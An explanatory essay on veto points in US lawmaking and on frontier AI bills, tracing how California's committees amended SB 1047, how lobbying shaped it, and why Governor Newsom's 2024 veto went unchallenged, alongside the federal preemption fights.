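# US veto points and frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to the federal preemption fights

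## What a veto point is, and what happens when nothing passes

Congress and the fifty state legislatures all make law. Congress may legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it, but one of these, commerce among the states, covers most modern business. States have a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, called the police power, which doesn't depend on a grant from the Constitution. A company that trains an AI model in California and sells access to it nationwide can therefore face federal rules as well as rules from any state where it has customers.

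Since 2024, state and federal legislators have tried to write rules for frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models. Their bills usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some bills add a threshold for cost or revenue, which excludes small firms. The bills target catastrophic harms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that state bills set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some proposals would have put duties on the developers of these models, while others would have stopped states from imposing those duties. Both kinds had to pass through a long series of stages, at any of which a person or body could stop them. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point.

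The idea of a veto point comes from research on health insurance. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, the political scientist Immergut (1990) asked why doctors blocked national health insurance in some European countries but failed to in others. Physicians in Switzerland, France and Sweden all objected to similar reforms. The Swedish doctors lost most heavily, even though they were scarcer than the other two groups and well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association. Immergut traced the difference to the "chain of decisions" that a proposal had to survive. A Swedish government with a secure majority in both houses could count on parliament to confirm its decisions. French governments had no such majority and had to bargain with parliament, and Swiss opponents could force a referendum. On this account, an interest group is strong where the constitution gives it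 a place to block proposals, and the same group with the same money may be weak in another country.

A related term is veto player, which Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines as a person or body that must agree before the status quo, the law that stays in force if nothing passes, can change. The veto players in American federal lawmaking are the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The theory concerns how much and how fast the law can change but does not predict the direction, as the Russell Sage Foundation's *George Tsebelis*, a short profile of his research, states explicitly. His list leaves out committees because a chamber can in principle act without them, but far more bills end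 in committee than on a president's desk, so the broader term, veto point, suits the practice better.

### The path of a state bill

California is the example here because so much of the AI industry has its headquarters there, and because other states follow broadly the same sequence. A member of the state Senate or Assembly introduces a bill, and a rules committee sends it to the committee that handles its subject. A bill with a cost to the state must also clear the appropriations committee. Members of each committee hear from the bill's author, outside experts and lobbyists, and may then pass the bill, pass it with amendments, or keep it. This last outcome appears as "held in committee" on the California State Assembly's flow chart. A held bill gets no floor vote, so most legislators never have to take a public position on it. According to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle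 of a Bill*, only a fraction of introduced bills ever reach the floor.

A veto point can also shape a bill that passes. A committee that can hold a bill can demand amendments before releasing it, and an author who wants a floor vote will often accept changes that he or she would otherwise refuse.

To pass on the floor, an ordinary bill needs a majority of all members, 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Bills that spend money or take effect at once need two-thirds. The second chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes. If the first chamber refuses, three members from each chamber meet in a conference committee to seek a version both can pass.

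The governor comes last, and normally has 12 days to sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Legislators can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in both houses. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly all of the 189 bills Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more than two-thirds, yet California's legislature last overrode a governor in 1979. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told CalMatters that legislators hold back out of party loyalty and self-protection, since an angry governor tends to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted to override. The governor's veto is therefore close to final in California, even when a bill passes by a wide margin. Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, the state's first major bill on frontier models, in September 2024.

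### The path of a federal bill

Bills in Congress also start in committee. Committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing, and most get none. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by September 2026. A bill that leaves committee still needs a place on the floor schedule, which the majority party's leaders control. In the House, a simple majority can then pass it.

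Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Under its rules, debate on most bills can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, and a minority that uses this rule to prevent a vote is filibustering. Once debate ends, 51 votes are enough to pass the bill, but 51 votes are not enough to end debate. In November 2025, the lawyer Bullock (2025) calculated in *AI Federalism* that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a law overriding state AI rules through the ordinary process. Those seven could ask for concessions in return for their votes.

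Both chambers must then pass an identical text. Sometimes they appoint a formal conference committee, and often their leaders negotiate, but either way a provision that one chamber approved can be dropped without a separate vote. The president may sign or veto the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end must start again in the next one, so opponents can sometimes defeat a bill just by delaying it.

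Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws tried two shortcuts in 2025. The first was reconciliation, a Senate procedure for budget legislation that needs only a simple majority, but whose provisions must affect the budget. Republicans used it to try to pass the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

The second shortcut is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, which Congress is expected to pass whatever else happens. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. A must-pass bill still needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but opposing an AI clause in it is harder, because a senator who dislikes the clause has to decide whether to hold up the whole defense bill over it. However, the clause's sponsors depend on the few people who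 negotiate the final text, and those negotiators have their own reasons to keep controversial provisions out.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so judges must set aside state laws that conflict with it. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides it into two kinds. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. In implied preemption, courts infer the override from the structure and purpose of the federal scheme. They may find that federal rules fill a whole field, as they have for nuclear safety, that a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or that the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress did not mean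 to displace the states' police powers, but it has applied that presumption unevenly. It may take years of litigation to settle how far a vague preemption clause reaches.

For AI policy, the more important distinction is between a floor and a ceiling. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that states may exceed but not fall below. Ceiling preemption stops states from going further than the federal rule. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. If the federal rule were a floor, Illinois could also require a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks the developer's safety practices. A ceiling would bar that requirement. The federal duty would be the same in both cases, but developers could face much more regulation under a floor.

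Congress has used both floors and ceilings, even for air pollution. *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, explains that the Clean Air Act lets states adopt stricter air-quality standards than the federal ones. For pollution from new cars, Congress overrode the states in 1967 and allowed only California to seek a waiver. Buzbee's *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) argues that a floor leaves other lawmakers free to respond if the federal standard turns out to be weak or outdated, whereas a ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time and can freeze it there. Supporters of ceilings answer that a single settled rule lets companies plan. Both arguments have force for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but the risk of an outdated rule seems to me harder to dismiss.

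*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a review of a century of new technologies for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that when Congress displaced state law, it typically substituted a federal rule of its own. The federal rule can be far weaker, as it was when Congress replaced Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food less than a month after it came into force. But the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field and must also regulate the private actors in it.

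An executive order directs executive branch officials and is not the kind of law that can preempt state law. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) concluded that the order on state AI laws that President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 did not preempt any of them and could not have done so. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has already given it, as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*. A president who wants to remove a state's AI law outright therefore needs a bill to pass the House and the Senate, with all their veto points.

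### One obstacle, two beneficiaries

The United States had no federal statute on frontier models throughout this period, which left states free to legislate. According to a count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow.

Suppose first that a state legislature passes a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the governor vetoes it. The status quo continues, so developers in that state still have no such duty. General law on fraud or negligence still applies to them, but no rule written for frontier models does. Any developer that lobbied against the bill has won, and the bill's supporters have lost, because of one official's decision.

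Now suppose the governor signs the bill. A senator responds with a federal bill that would set a ceiling on state regulation and override the state's requirement. It gets 55 votes but fails because ending debate takes 60. The state law survives because it is now part of the status quo. The Senate's 60-vote threshold therefore helps the advocates of regulation and hurts the developer, which would have benefited from a veto point in the state capitol.

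A governor's veto protects developers from only one state's bill, and they may have to fight a similar bill in another state a month later. A failed preemption bill leaves all fifty states free to act. This is one reason companies that resist state regulation may come to want federal regulation. Carmakers opposed California's emissions limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. Food manufacturers made a similar shift on nutrition labels.

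Whatever passes also becomes the new status quo, so it matters a great deal who passes a bill first. If the senator had found five more votes and the ceiling had become law, anyone who later wanted to lift it would have needed 60 votes too.

Training a new model has never been part of this chain, because developers in the United States have not needed a legislature's approval to begin. Federal testing before release has rested on agreements with the companies. The order that the White House issued in June 2026, after months of debate, created only a voluntary framework, according to CSIS. That month the government also used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not restrict the company's ability to build them. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026,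 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws.

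## How California's committees rewrote SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill went through six committees, any of which could have held it, and ten amended versions before it reached Governor Newsom in September. The amendments removed its dedicated regulator and most of the state's power to penalize a developer before anything went wrong.

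### The bill as Wiener introduced it

Wiener's first text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations or those that could be expected to match such a model on the usual benchmarks. The benchmark test kept developers from escaping the law by training more efficiently. The definition set no minimum training cost. Wiener estimated that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill therefore mostly concerned the next generation of models.

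A developer's duties depended on whether its model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could make certain disasters much easier to cause. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of similar severity.

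Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out such a capability with a margin for safety. If it could, it filed a certificate under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill. If it could not, it had to protect the model from theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol". This was a legally binding safety framework that had to set out the tests the developer would run and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The bill required outside auditors only "as appropriate". The developer also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person would use it to cause one of the listed disasters, or that the model would cause one itself. A similar duty applied to release.

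Companies that rented out very large computing clusters also had duties when a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask whether it meant to use a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut off the computing in an emergency. These companies and model developers also had to publish uniform prices.

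A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, funded by fees from developers, would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, issued safety standards and accredited auditors. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue, and a court could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of building the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Courts could order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but they could impose fines without either.

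### Six committees

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the official legislative history, gives these votes:

| Stage | Date in 2024 | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | April 2 | 9–0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization | April 23 | 11–0 |
| Senate Appropriations | May 16 | 5–0 |
| Senate floor | May 21 | 32–1 |
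| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | June 18 | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary | July 2 | 9–1 |
| Assembly Appropriations | August 15 | 11–3 |
| Assembly floor | August 28 | 48–16 |
| Senate agreement to Assembly changes | August 29 | 30–9 |

At the first hearing, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill was a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first certifying that it was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that this misread the text, since a developer that could not certify safety in advance could still train a model if it took the listed precautions. The staff expected most developers to be in that position. They agreed that the language was vague, because so many of the duties depended on the word "reasonable", and suggested strengthening the oversight, perhaps through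 mandatory audits. Wiener promised to keep working to clarify the requirements.

By June the bill no longer included the benchmark test, and Wiener had added a cost test. The bill now covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. This answered the complaint that the bill would burden startups, though opponents kept making that complaint.

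The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the largest changes of the early summer, and several of them tightened the bill. Its staff described the changes in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The committee removed the exemption for developers who certified their own models as harmless, so everyone who trained a covered model would need a protocol. It also required third-party audits from 2028. Because a duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might have required developers only to try, the committee replaced it with a flat prohibition.

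Other changes made the bill less strict. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, had feared having to build a kill switch that worked on other people's computers. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. It also replaced the duty not to begin training a model that posed an unreasonable risk with a duty to take "reasonable measures" against such risks. After June 18, SB 1047 could still have kept a dangerous model off the market, but it no longer barred developers from training one. The staff's commentary does not discuss this change, which mattered more than most of those it does.

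The committee left one problem with open-source models unsolved. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model (one given further training) until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. Meta, which publishes its models openly, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024).

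Wiener had agreed with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to rework the bill's enforcement and its protections for whistleblowers. The first committee vote against the bill came there on July 2.

### The suspense file

Each chamber's appropriations committee puts bills that would cost the state more than a set amount on a list called the suspense file. Days or weeks later, it releases or holds every bill on the list at a single hearing. The official reason is to compare the costs of all the bills together, but the practice also lets the leadership kill a bill quietly.

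SB 1047 went through the suspense file twice. The Senate committee put it on the file on May 6 and released it on May 16. The Assembly committee put it on the file on August 7 and released it on August 15. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) lists the August 15 results for more than 300 measures. The committee held about three in ten of them, including a bill for a state AI research hub and one on AI-generated images. SB 313, which would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, had ended on the Senate's file the previous year. The August list gives each measure's number, author, brief subject and outcome, but no reasons. SB 1047's entry reads "Do pass as amended."

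Given these odds, the weeks before the August hearing were the best time to ask for changes, so Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, made its requests then. On July 23, two weeks before the bill went on the file, Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood and promised to do so only if the legislature made every change it listed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the bill.

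### The amendments of August 15

Anthropic's main request was to change when the state could act. It wanted developers to have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but to decide its contents themselves. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best practices in AI safety, so officials who enforced detailed standards in advance might enforce the wrong ones. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product, it had found many ambiguities.

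The clearest result was the removal of the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic had requested. Other critics had complained about the overhead of a new agency. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes the changes from the sponsors' side. Three of the division's jobs moved to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance, and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which the privacy committee had created to supervise the division, survived and grew from five members to nine.

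The amendment also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. Anthropic had asked for this among its minor points, and the Chamber of Commerce had objected to criminal liability. Developers would now send the attorney general a "statement of compliance" instead of a sworn certificate. The amendment did not create a special civil penalty for a false statement, but Calvin says the existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply.

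Civil penalties changed more, as the attorney general could now seek them only where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, a legislative tracker's summary, mentions one exception, for companies that stopped employees from giving information to the attorney general. Limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat was the main change Anthropic wanted, though the company had proposed keeping them for failing to publish a protocol or lying about one.

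The amendments also changed the legal standard. The earlier text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the new one required "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. The new standard concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, and courts routinely apply it in negligence cases. Judges would weigh the quality of the developer's protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken enough care. Anthropic had proposed that test, but only for use after a catastrophe. The change was probably smaller than it sounds, because the June text already said that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

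It is less clear whether the amendments narrowed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The amendments removed full shutdown and deletion of the model from the list of remedies. Anthropic had asked for a milder version of deletion, in which the developer would keep a few copies under heavy security. But the June text had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the August text relied on California's general rule, which lets a court act against a wrong that threatens irreparable injury. Anthropic read the amended bill as still letting the attorney general use injunctions to enforce all of it before any harm had occurred.

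Two of the changes benefited open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The second change made the original developer responsible for harm from a modified model only if its own work had caused or "materially enabled" that harm.

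Wiener also accepted several smaller requests from Anthropic. Developers would publish their protocols, with redactions, instead of filing them privately. They would record specific tests before release rather than before training, and the bill dropped its uniform pricing rule. Two amendments instead made the bill stricter for auditors. The state's rules for them became binding, and those who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face civil penalties.

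Some provisions that Anthropic had objected to stayed in the bill. These were identity checks on cloud customers, which the company considered a duplicate of federal rules, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days, and whistleblower protections that it thought too broad. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It said that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this, and that the burden on companies like itself was feasible. Although this was not an endorsement, a leading developer had now told the governor that it could accept the bill.

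Other critics changed their positions less. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in the US House, credited Wiener with "great improvements" and singled out the new public reporting, but still asked the legislature not to pass the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They thought that the science of testing models was too undeveloped to support such a law, that the bill would push developers away from open models, and that Congress should handle the subject.

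### What the votes show

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting. The 48 votes were seven more than the 41 needed to pass the bill and six short of the 54 needed to override a veto. Some press reports gave an earlier, incomplete tally. Wicks voted for the bill. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day.

The amendments do not seem to have won over many senators. The Senate voted 32 to 1 for a much stricter bill in May and 30 to 9 for the weaker version in August. Probably few people outside the field had been paying attention in May, and a summer of lobbying had made the vote politically risky. The amendments' effect in the Assembly is less clear. With a margin of seven, a few members who needed some sign that Wiener had listened to the industry could have decided the result, but nobody has shown that such members existed.

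A critic could fairly say that the committees blocked restraint piece by piece. In June the bill lost its only rule against training a model, and in August it lost the regulator and most penalties for violations that had not yet hurt anyone. These parts would have let the state step in early, which matters a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) had called the bill the "bare minimum" on August 7, eight days before the last round of cuts.

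The duties that survived were still substantial. A frontier developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, submit to outside audits and be able to shut its model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The committees made the audits stronger than in Wiener's original bill. Congress had enacted nothing comparable. On balance, the committees produced a bill that could pass, but the state would mostly have acted after the fact.

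It is unknown how many of these concessions the committees demanded, because the Appropriations Committee gave no reasons and the sponsors presented the August changes as Wiener's own. Wiener said publicly that he had "accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). The concessions did not oblige opponents to drop their objections. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all objected to the bill, and when the legislature sent it to Newsom on September 9, he was the only official its opponents still had to persuade.

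## How the governor's veto stopped SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 began writing to Newsom before the legislature had passed it. On August 15, 2024, the day the Assembly's appropriations committee released the bill, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, asked him to veto it if it passed. To defeat the bill on the Assembly floor, opponents had to hold its supporters to 40 votes, but to get a veto they had to persuade only Newsom. They had several weeks to do so, because he had until September 30 to act on bills that reached him at the end of the session.

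### The case for a veto

OpenAI's objection was mostly about who should regulate. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21 and sent Newsom a copy. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the specialists to handle them, and that states competing for those specialists would spread them too thin. It said states could deal with issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data center construction. The company also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

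Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state overseeing them, not to what they would require. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based.

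His answer covers companies that leave California, but Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would keep their models out of the state. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. She also thought the bill aimed at the wrong harms, because she saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties and ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. Her complaint about kill switches was out of date, since the June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

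Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose district is in San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported that she might have opposed it because Wiener could one day run against her daughter for her seat. Pelosi denied any connection, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, also asked for more work on the bill. As fellow Democrats, Pelosi and Breed gave Newsom, himself a former San Francisco mayor, political cover that the companies could not.

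The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including the National Venture Capital Association, wrote in opposition to the bill on September 6, after it had passed. They compared a model developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine. The comparison fit the early-summer version of the bill better than the version that reached Newsom, because the August amendments had narrowed a developer's responsibility for models that other people modified. The groups also objected to the identity checks on cloud customers and warned that the state would lose tax revenue in a difficult budget year.

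Most startups would never spend $100 million on training a model, but many build on models that larger companies publish openly, and their investors feared that developers facing liability would stop publishing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same argument on behalf of small businesses. Wiener counted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's most vocal opponents and said he had met with it, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

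NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, wrote with seven other groups that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have punished their misuse. They added that the $100 million threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing, which nobody could be sure of because large customers negotiate private discounts. This uncertainty would have mattered for a model that cost close to $100 million, but hardly for one that cost three times as much.

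### The case for a signature

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, and the three advocacy groups that sponsored it. Elon Musk was one of the few supporters whose own company, the Grok developer xAI, might have had to comply. He wrote on August 26 that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had favored regulating AI for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any technology that may endanger the public.

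The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported that more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a letter to Newsom. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. Anthropic's guarded letter of August 21 was probably more useful to supporters than either, because it weakened the claim that no leading developer could accept the bill.

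Newsom was frank about the lobbying. He told the Los Angeles Times in September that SB 1047 was one of the rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". At a technology conference that month, he said the bill had "created its own weather system".

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday, September 29, one day before the deadline. He objected mainly to its threshold of computing power and cost. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as models above the threshold, or more so, and that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The California Chamber of Commerce had made this point three weeks earlier, when it called the bill's definition both too broad and too narrow.

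The objection has some merit, since a modest model trained on biological data could help a weapon maker more than a large general one. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left even the large ones uncovered. The benchmark test in Wiener's original bill would have covered efficient general models, though perhaps not a specialized biological one. After a minimum training cost replaced that test to spare startups, business groups could complain that the bill was too narrow.

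Supporters also had a practical reason for using size. Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it will use, but it can't know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it. SB 1047 used size only to decide who had to test. The tests would then have measured the system's "actual risks", which Newsom wanted the law to consider. In his office's published reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

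Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions, or handled sensitive data. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, had similarly criticized the bill, telling KQED that it regulated a technology instead of its harmful applications.

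Whether Newsom's criticism is right depends on the harm. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, it makes sense to intervene at the bank, since the same model may be harmless in a word processor. But Wiener was concerned with catastrophic harms. After the veto, he told KQED that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. A person can seek that kind of help from an ordinary chatbot, which is a basic use of a model. Once a developer has published a model openly, it has little control over how people use it, so any precautions must come before release. Wiener therefore had the stronger argument on catastrophic misuse. Newsom's criticism would have been more persuasive against a bill about discrimination or privacy.

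The message's third argument was about evidence. Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI capabilities are developing. Lofgren had complained in an August letter that the bill was not based on sound evidence. Her letter and his message both contain the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". This does not prove that his staff worked from her letter, but his reasoning on this point was close to hers.

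Wiener called the charge "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped write the bill. That is an appeal to authority, and it does not answer Lofgren's more specific point that no standard tests existed for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Hinton gave a better reply in his statement supporting the bill, saying that forty years ago nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. If leading experts could not foresee this, studying trends may not give much warning either. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, added that catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

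The test records, published protocols and incident reports that the bill required would also have supplied some of the missing evidence. The lack of standard tests was a good reason to avoid fixed technical requirements, which the August version mostly did by requiring reasonable care, but it was a weaker reason to require no testing at all. Newsom himself wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

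Newsom also argued that any framework must keep pace with the technology. He did not mention that the bill allowed the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold. NetChoice and its partners had attacked that power because it would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". The bill's opponents objected to both options open to a legislature, which can fix the definition in the statute, where it will become outdated, or let an agency revise it, which makes it less predictable.

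### What Newsom accepted

Newsom sided with Wiener on the role of the states. He rejected the view that California had no part in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence and science. He also wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that the consequences for bad actors must be severe and enforceable.

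Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, although OpenAI got the veto it wanted. Lofgren praised the veto the same day and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors regulation, then wrote to Pelosi and other House members who had asked for the veto. The group urged them to pass the parts of the bill they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

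Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season, on subjects such as election deepfakes and watermarks, so the veto did not reflect a general refusal to regulate the industry. When he vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts to advise on new rules, and their report later helped shape SB 53. Brice notes that one of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million.

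Wiener said that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature, and that he would have welcomed its criticisms while there was still time for changes. In August he had told KQED that he made the latest amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. A legislative committee can rewrite part of a bill, but a California governor can only accept or reject a policy bill as a whole. A governor who wants changes must therefore ask for them before the bill passes, and by Wiener's account Newsom did not.

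Why Newsom vetoed the bill remains a matter of opinion. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical dispute may have thought a veto was the safer choice. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, blamed the wealth and power of the largest companies. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit what Newsom did.

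### Why nobody overrode the veto

An override needs two-thirds of all the seats in each house, which means 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), an official list of pending vetoes, puts "Vote required: 27" beside SB 1047. Compare the last votes on the bill:

| House | Votes for the bill | Needed to override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
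| Senate | 30 | 27 | +3 |
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | −6 |

Because the threshold counts all seats, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Fifteen Assembly members had not voted on August 28, and six of them could have closed the gap if all 48 supporters had held firm. Democrats had enough members to do this without more Republican votes. They held 62 Assembly seats, and FastDemocracy's list of the 48 supporters includes two Republicans, so 16 Democrats had voted no or had not voted. But six of those 16 would have had to defy a governor of their own party for a bill they had declined to support when the political risk was much lower.

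The legislative calendar also made an override difficult. Joint recesses did not count toward the 60 days lawmakers had to override the veto. But the two-year session was due to end on November 30 (California State Assembly, 2024). The bill's official history ends with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

Six more votes for SB 1047 would probably not have changed the outcome. That year Newsom also vetoed a drug-pricing bill of Wiener's that had passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Wiener told CalMatters that this was "a really, deeply bad veto" and that legislators should override governors from time to time, but he did not ask them to override this one. Kousser offered another reason for legislators' restraint, saying that some are happy for the governor to kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it.

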